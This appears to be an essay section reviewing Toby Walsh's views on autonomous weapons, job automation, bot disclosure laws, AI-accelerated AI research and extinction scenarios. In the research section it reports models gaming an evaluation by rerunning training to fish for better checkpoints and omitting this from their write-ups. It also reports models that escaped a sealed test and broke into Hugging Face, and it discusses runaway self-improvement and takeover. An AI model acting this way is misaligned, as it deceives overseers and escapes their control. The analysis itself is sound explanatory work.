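In December 2016 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states had banned blinding lasers, agreed to start formal discussions on autonomous weapons. Walsh (2017), in *Beware the Killer Robots*, counted 19 governments in favour of a ban. He complained that diplomats from Australia, a leader in earlier arms control, were among the most resistant. He wrote that an undeclared arms race had already begun.

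Almost ten years later, in November 2026, the convention's 128 members met in Geneva to decide what should follow. Euronews' *Countries to decide future of ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo XIV both urged them to adopt stricter rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is many more than the earlier 19, but the figures aren't quite comparable because a binding agreement could allow some autonomous weapons and regulate their use.

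The talks ended before dawn on 21 November with much less than those states wanted. The members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years, because some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and that the text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stronger text. In 2023, Walsh accused Russia of using that rule to stall.

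Farge describes growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It is harder to establish how often these weapons attack without a human decision, because an observer who sees a drone strike can't tell whether a person or software chose the target. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told AFP that armies were deploying autonomous technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase also covers software that only suggests targets to people.

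Walsh's urgency in 2015 now looks justified, but it is too late for the pre-emptive ban he wanted. His argument about land mines still shows that a later ban is possible in principle. However, states would have to give up weapons that they or their enemies are using, and several of those states have a veto.

Some observers and former officers told Reuters that governments should consider a process outside the convention. Supporters of the mine treaty did this in the 1990s, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize them without binding the main producers. Walsh's 2023 suggestion of starting with autonomous nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons aimed at people seems more promising than a ban on all offensive ones. Armies would have to give up less, and a rule about targets would avoid the argument over whether a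 sentry gun is defensive.

### How many jobs are at risk

The best-known estimate of AI's threat to work came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who concluded in 2013 that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk of automation within about two decades. Walsh (2017) explains their method in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. At a workshop, a small group of economists and machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as at risk or not, choosing only ones they felt confident about. They labelled 37 as at risk. Frey and Osborne then trained a program to predict these labels from a government database describing each occupation, and applied it to 702 occupations.

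Of the occupations the program marked as at risk, 94 per cent had already been given that label by the people at the workshop. This shows only that the program reproduced their labels well, so if they were too pessimistic, its predictions also overstated the risk.

Walsh also disputed particular results, such as the study's high automation risk for bicycle repair. A robot might one day be able to repair bicycles, but the work is fiddly and poorly paid, and few shops would buy an expensive machine to do it. According to Mal Warwick on Books, Walsh argues more generally in *2062* that automating low-paid work may not be economically viable. In the 2017 book, he expected machines to take work from journalists but not from oral surgeons.

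To test the labels, Walsh gave the same 70 occupations to much larger groups in January and February 2017. He surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and, for comparison, 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site written by academics. He also asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a computer that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table gives the median answers.

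| Group | Occupations at risk, out of 70 | 10 per cent chance | 50 per cent chance | 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 33 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 37 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers' median matched the Oxford workshop's count, and both groups of experts were more cautious. Even the robotics experts classed about two in five of the occupations as at risk. Walsh did not rerun the Oxford program with the new labels, so his survey doesn't give a new figure to replace the 47 per cent.

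The readers were a poor sample of the public. Most had degrees, and they found the survey through an article about a computer beating top poker players, which also introduced them to the Oxford study. The experts' dates for a 90 per cent chance also deserve little weight. The last three options on the questionnaire were 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh doesn't say what end date he used to calculate 2109 and 2118.

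The middle column is more solid and gave *2062* its title. It may also help explain why that book gives later dates than his 2016 paper. He had asked his colleagues between the two, and they were more cautious than he was.

Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than the public feared. That seems less likely in 2026. He listed natural language among the fundamental obstacles, but computers now write and converse fluently. Frey and Osborne had counted creativity as a barrier to automation, but AI systems have since found original proofs of long-open mathematical problems. Progress on physical work has been slower, so bicycle repairers may well keep their jobs longer than some office workers whom the experts thought safe.

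None of these figures is a forecast of unemployment, because new kinds of work may replace the old. *2062* gives no net figure, and Walsh says nobody can give one. *More than programming?* (2023) cites a March 1964 memo that warned of mass unemployment from technology, which never came. It also cites the example of horses, whose prospects looked good in 1900, before machines replaced them. Past recoveries in employment are some comfort, but they happened while people could still do many things that machines could not.

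### Red flags for machines

Walsh also wanted closer oversight of self-driving car trials on public roads. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) criticised Nevada, the first place to legislate for such cars, for not requiring them to be identifiable to other drivers. He suggested special number plates or a flashing magenta light, and wanted the cars to broadcast their position and speed to nearby vehicles. Other drivers could then allow for a car that might brake or turn differently from one driven by a person.

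This was part of a broader proposal, the Turing red flag law. It is named after Alan Turing, whose test is whether a computer can pass for a person, and an 1865 British law that required someone to walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. Under Walsh's version, designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent", whether a person or a machine. Besides cars, he applied the idea to virtual assistants, online poker and computer-written text, which he admitted was a grey area.

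He accepted that some deception might be useful, for instance in interactive fiction or, more controversially, in robot companions for the elderly. Some people thought the law premature, but he replied that people readily credit machines with feelings and abilities they lack, so machines would fool people long before matching them, as has since happened with chatbots.

Legislators have since adopted much of the idea. A 2018 California law forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes further and requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. Both laws protect people, but Walsh also wanted machines to identify themselves to other machines. That part of his proposal may matter more as people use software agents to shop and negotiate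 for them.

### Ten predictions for 2050

The book closes with ten predictions for 2050:

1. The law will ban people from driving.
2. People will see a doctor every day, in the form of a computer.
3. Marilyn Monroe will be back in the movies.
4. A computer will hire and fire people.
5. People will talk to the rooms they are in.
6. A robot will rob a bank.
7. Germany will lose at football to a team of robots.
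8. Ships, planes and trains without crews will cross the globe.
9. Television news will need no humans to make it.
10. People will live on after death as computer imitations.

The first prediction has been partly borne out. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, but no country has banned people from driving. Walsh reasoned that human drivers would come to seem too dangerous once machines were clearly safer. A ban would require a political decision as well as capable self-driving cars, and the political process has hardly begun.

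The prediction about television is also partly true. China's state news agency introduced a computer-generated newsreader in 2018, and software can now write the script, but newsrooms still rely on people to find and check stories. The last prediction has come true early in a crude form, since companies already sell chatbots that imitate the dead using their messages and recordings. Walsh had allowed 33 years for these changes, none of which requires a machine more intelligent than people.

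## AI that helps to build AI, and what Walsh says now

Two of Walsh's 2016 arguments imply predictions about AI research. He argued that a machine can be good at a task without being able to improve how machines learn, so AI should contribute little to the methods people use to build AI. He also expected diminishing returns, so progress should slow as researchers use up the easy improvements. In 2017 AI did too little research for anyone to test either prediction. Several groups tried in 2026. Their results look contradictory, partly because some measured how much AI helps human researchers and others measured how well it does research alone.

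### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

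The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

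Even a doubling would imply a lot of help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not work on the report. Progress comes from training models with more computing power and from finding better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, algorithms have to improve three times as fast:

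$$\frac{1}{2} + 3 \times \frac{1}{2} = 2.$$

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computer time for experiments. If the two matter equally and computer time stays on its old trend, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes about nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the increase in labour needed at four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from their internal models.

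If that is roughly right, Walsh was correct about diminishing returns, since ten times the labour produced only twice the progress. But progress still sped up, because AI supplied the labour. The tenfold figure depends heavily on the square-root rule, which was assumed rather than measured.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Some critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company began training models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models also show one doubling, in late 2025, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks they matter less now, but its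 reasons are redacted.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at the computer time that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company whose researchers work faster also has a strong reason to give them more experiments to run. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

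$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for research})^{0.45}.$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for just over half of the gain, and Tadepalli puts AI's share of the whole acceleration below 50 per cent. This would also shrink Cotra's estimate, since tripling the rate would take three times as much of each input instead of nine times as much labour. If a runaway needs more chips at every step, it can't go faster than companies can build and power them.

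In November 2026 OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held back from training. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it gave probability $p$ to the piece that actually follows, its penalty is $-\log p$, which is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows as $p$ falls. The pretraining loss is the average penalty. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

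That is a striking change, but it doesn't show its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that the gains from ordinary human research over that period then arrived all at once. A backlog like that would produce a burst of progress without any feedback from AI.

A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls also isn't a sevenfold change in how fast ability grows. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The broader capability indices show no matching break, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this mismatch, METR researchers suggested on 5 December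 that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, but this is only a hypothesis. Walsh's old quibble about the scale of intelligence is now a practical problem, since two reasonable scales give different results for the same year.

### When AI works alone

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether a model could invent a training method by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and two models that had never seen the paper about it. Each model got 3,000 hours on AI chips, had no internet access and was asked to beat a strong existing method. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a method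 that brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated near-identical training runs to improve their scores through random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model in training. Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training but still failed to match its result, so inventing the idea wasn't the only difficulty. Self-improvement depends on knowing which changes are improvements, and these models gave misleading answers about that.

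Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a less well-defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

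The agents' early ideas were close to the human authors' ideas. The agents then tested them on small or artificial data sets, got negative results and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

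The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. This is unlikely to explain such low scores, and Kirgis and colleagues published the material for one paper so that others can judge. The bigger limitation is that the two studies cover only three research questions between them. Their models are also no longer the latest. Owen and Bye expect recent models to do far better than those of a year earlier, and Anthropic's staff use models that the company hasn't released.

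None of this contradicts METR, which also reports that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" there. For now, people choose the questions and judge the answers, and AI does much of the work in between. Walsh's prediction is wrong if he meant that AI would not help improve how people make AI, but it has held so far if he meant that AI could not take over the job.

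### From a faster pace to a runaway

There is good evidence, at least at Anthropic, that AI speeds up AI research, though the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. This doesn't show that the speed-up feeds on itself, which would require each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner still. Runaway growth would require that to continue until machines are far beyond people, without a shortage of ideas, chips or time for experiments stopping it.

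METR's main estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in the last year. That progress is the first stage in the table, which shows how long three more stages of the same size would take under different assumptions.

| What happens to the pace after the first stage | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It drops back to the old rate | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 84 months |
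| It stays at twice the old rate | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| It goes to 3, 4 and 5 times the old rate | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months | 4.8 months | 30.8 months |
| It doubles after every stage | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 22.5 months |

If the pace keeps doubling, the total time never passes 24 months. There is still feedback if the pace rises by the same amount after each stage, but the total time then grows without limit. These two assumptions differ by only two months in the second stage, and all four assumptions give the same first year, which is about as much as METR has measured.

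Cotra argues that feedback is a reasonable default expectation, since better models should speed up researchers further. If the feedback compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She adds that Anthropic needs ever more help from AI just to stay at the doubled pace, because the remaining ideas get harder to find. By that reasoning, even a straight line on the chart would involve a growing contribution from AI. But nostalgebraist finds roughly straight lines before and after each company's break, which a single improvement in training would also produce.

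Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026), who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, takes this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He concedes that bottlenecks could still appear, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. That analysis bears directly on Walsh's argument from diminishing returns, so its absence matters more here than uncertainty about whether the speed-up is a factor of 1.5 or 2.

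Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, reply that a singularity requires a machine that repeatedly improves itself and surpasses human intelligence, and that Altman's products do neither. A model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so the one that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Improving it takes another round of training, which people start. Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that people and machines are moving up a single scale of intelligence. They blame the break-in on poor security at OpenAI.

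Good's argument needs only a machine skilled enough at AI research to design a better successor, so the fixed settings and the missing ladder matter little to it. Epoch's test shows that researchers can compare people and machines at that work. Riemer and Peter make a better point when they say that people still start and direct each round. Altman spoke too soon by Walsh's definition as well, because AI was speeding up the work of the people who redesign it, but no machine had taken over the redesign and set off exponential growth.

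### *God AI* and the five scenarios

In his 2018 book *2062*, Walsh gave ten reasons to doubt that a singularity is inevitable. In *The Shortest History of AI* (2025), he advised readers not to panic. The longest chapter of his next book, *God AI* (September 2026), is about threats to human existence.

Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, reviewed *God AI* for The Point. He recommends it as a clear introduction to the most extreme danger of AI, and reports that Walsh expects machines more intelligent than people, probably within this lifetime. Walsh also gives reasons why people might be unable to build them. For example, nobody imagines bees creating something more intelligent than a bee, so it is odd to assume that people could do the equivalent. But Walsh also writes that corporations are already superintelligent in a sense, since no person can make an iPhone from scratch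 but Apple can. This weakens the bee analogy, because if people can build an organisation that does what none of them could do alone, the limits of individual intelligence don't determine what they can build.

Browne considers the chapter on extinction the weakest. It discusses theoretical cobalt bombs, "mirror life" and a genetic bottleneck hundreds of years in the making, but leaves out wars, famines and diseases that could kill billions without ending the species. Walsh calls the lessons from past extinctions "disappointingly modest". Browne's complaint is partly about the subject, since a chapter on extinction has to distinguish extinction from other disasters. But a reader who wants to know what AI might do would probably learn more from the familiar dangers, which Walsh covers in later chapters.

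Browne's other criticism is more damaging. Walsh links the fear of extinction to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and describes their followers as "white male geeks". Browne can't see why their fears should be wrong if Walsh's own are credible. The kind of people who hold a belief is poor evidence of whether it is true, and Walsh now shares at least part of the fear of extinction.

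Walsh explained which part in *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, an article published by the Australian Human Rights Institute in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee there, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Walsh responded with five scenarios, ordered roughly from vaguest to most precise and, he argues, from least to most probable.

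Walsh thinks the least probable scenario is that a superintelligence kills us in a way we can't foresee. He writes that asking people to predict the method is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Next is Bostrom's machine, which is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* lists engineered pandemics, nuclear miscalculation and social disruption through misinformation among the other scenarios.

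Walsh gives no probabilities, and the ordering is doubtful for the vaguest scenario, an unforeseen method. A vague description covers more possible events than a precise one, which tends to make it more probable. An unforeseen method is hard to prepare for, but that doesn't make it unlikely. Walsh's better reason for reassurance is that superintelligence is "still perhaps some distance away", because solving particular problems is not the same as surpassing people at everything. He admits that readers may be less optimistic now that AI has solved one of the seven most famous open problems in mathematics.

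### Intelligence and power

Walsh argues that the paperclip scenario "confuses intelligence with power". A machine trying to cover the planet in factories would need planning permission, and even then it would face public outcry, lawsuits and activists in front of the bulldozers. Very intelligent people seldom get their way just by being intelligent, and Walsh sees no reason why a machine would. Browne reports that in *God AI*, Walsh accuses AI's promoters of the same mistake.

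This is a good answer to anyone who assumes a superintelligence could do anything, and it applies however machines become superintelligent. But planning law works only against a project that people can see and that needs their cooperation. The models that broke into Hugging Face didn't need permission, and protesters couldn't have physically blocked them. Planning law couldn't stop an engineered virus either. Walsh seems to allow for this, since he ranks the paperclip factory as less probable than the scenarios that come after it.

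Walsh's campaign against autonomous weapons creates a further difficulty for his argument. The need to persuade soldiers is one form of the friction he counts on in the paperclip case, and he says himself that autonomous weapons remove that need. Corporations and governments already have a great deal of power, and they are putting AI to work in their offices, laboratories and armies. If they kept handing power over to a machine, it would not have to start with none and seize it.

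*God AI* therefore departs less from Walsh's earlier views than its subject suggests. In 2016 he already expected superhuman machines around the middle of the century, and "within this lifetime" is compatible with that. He can also take extinction seriously without accepting an intelligence explosion, because a machine that reached superhuman ability slowly could still be dangerous, and an engineered pandemic might require much less capable AI. His order of priorities has changed, however. In 2017 he wanted people to deal with weapons and jobs before worrying about superintelligence, but the longest chapter of *God AI* is about extinction, and the harms that AI already causes come in later chapters.
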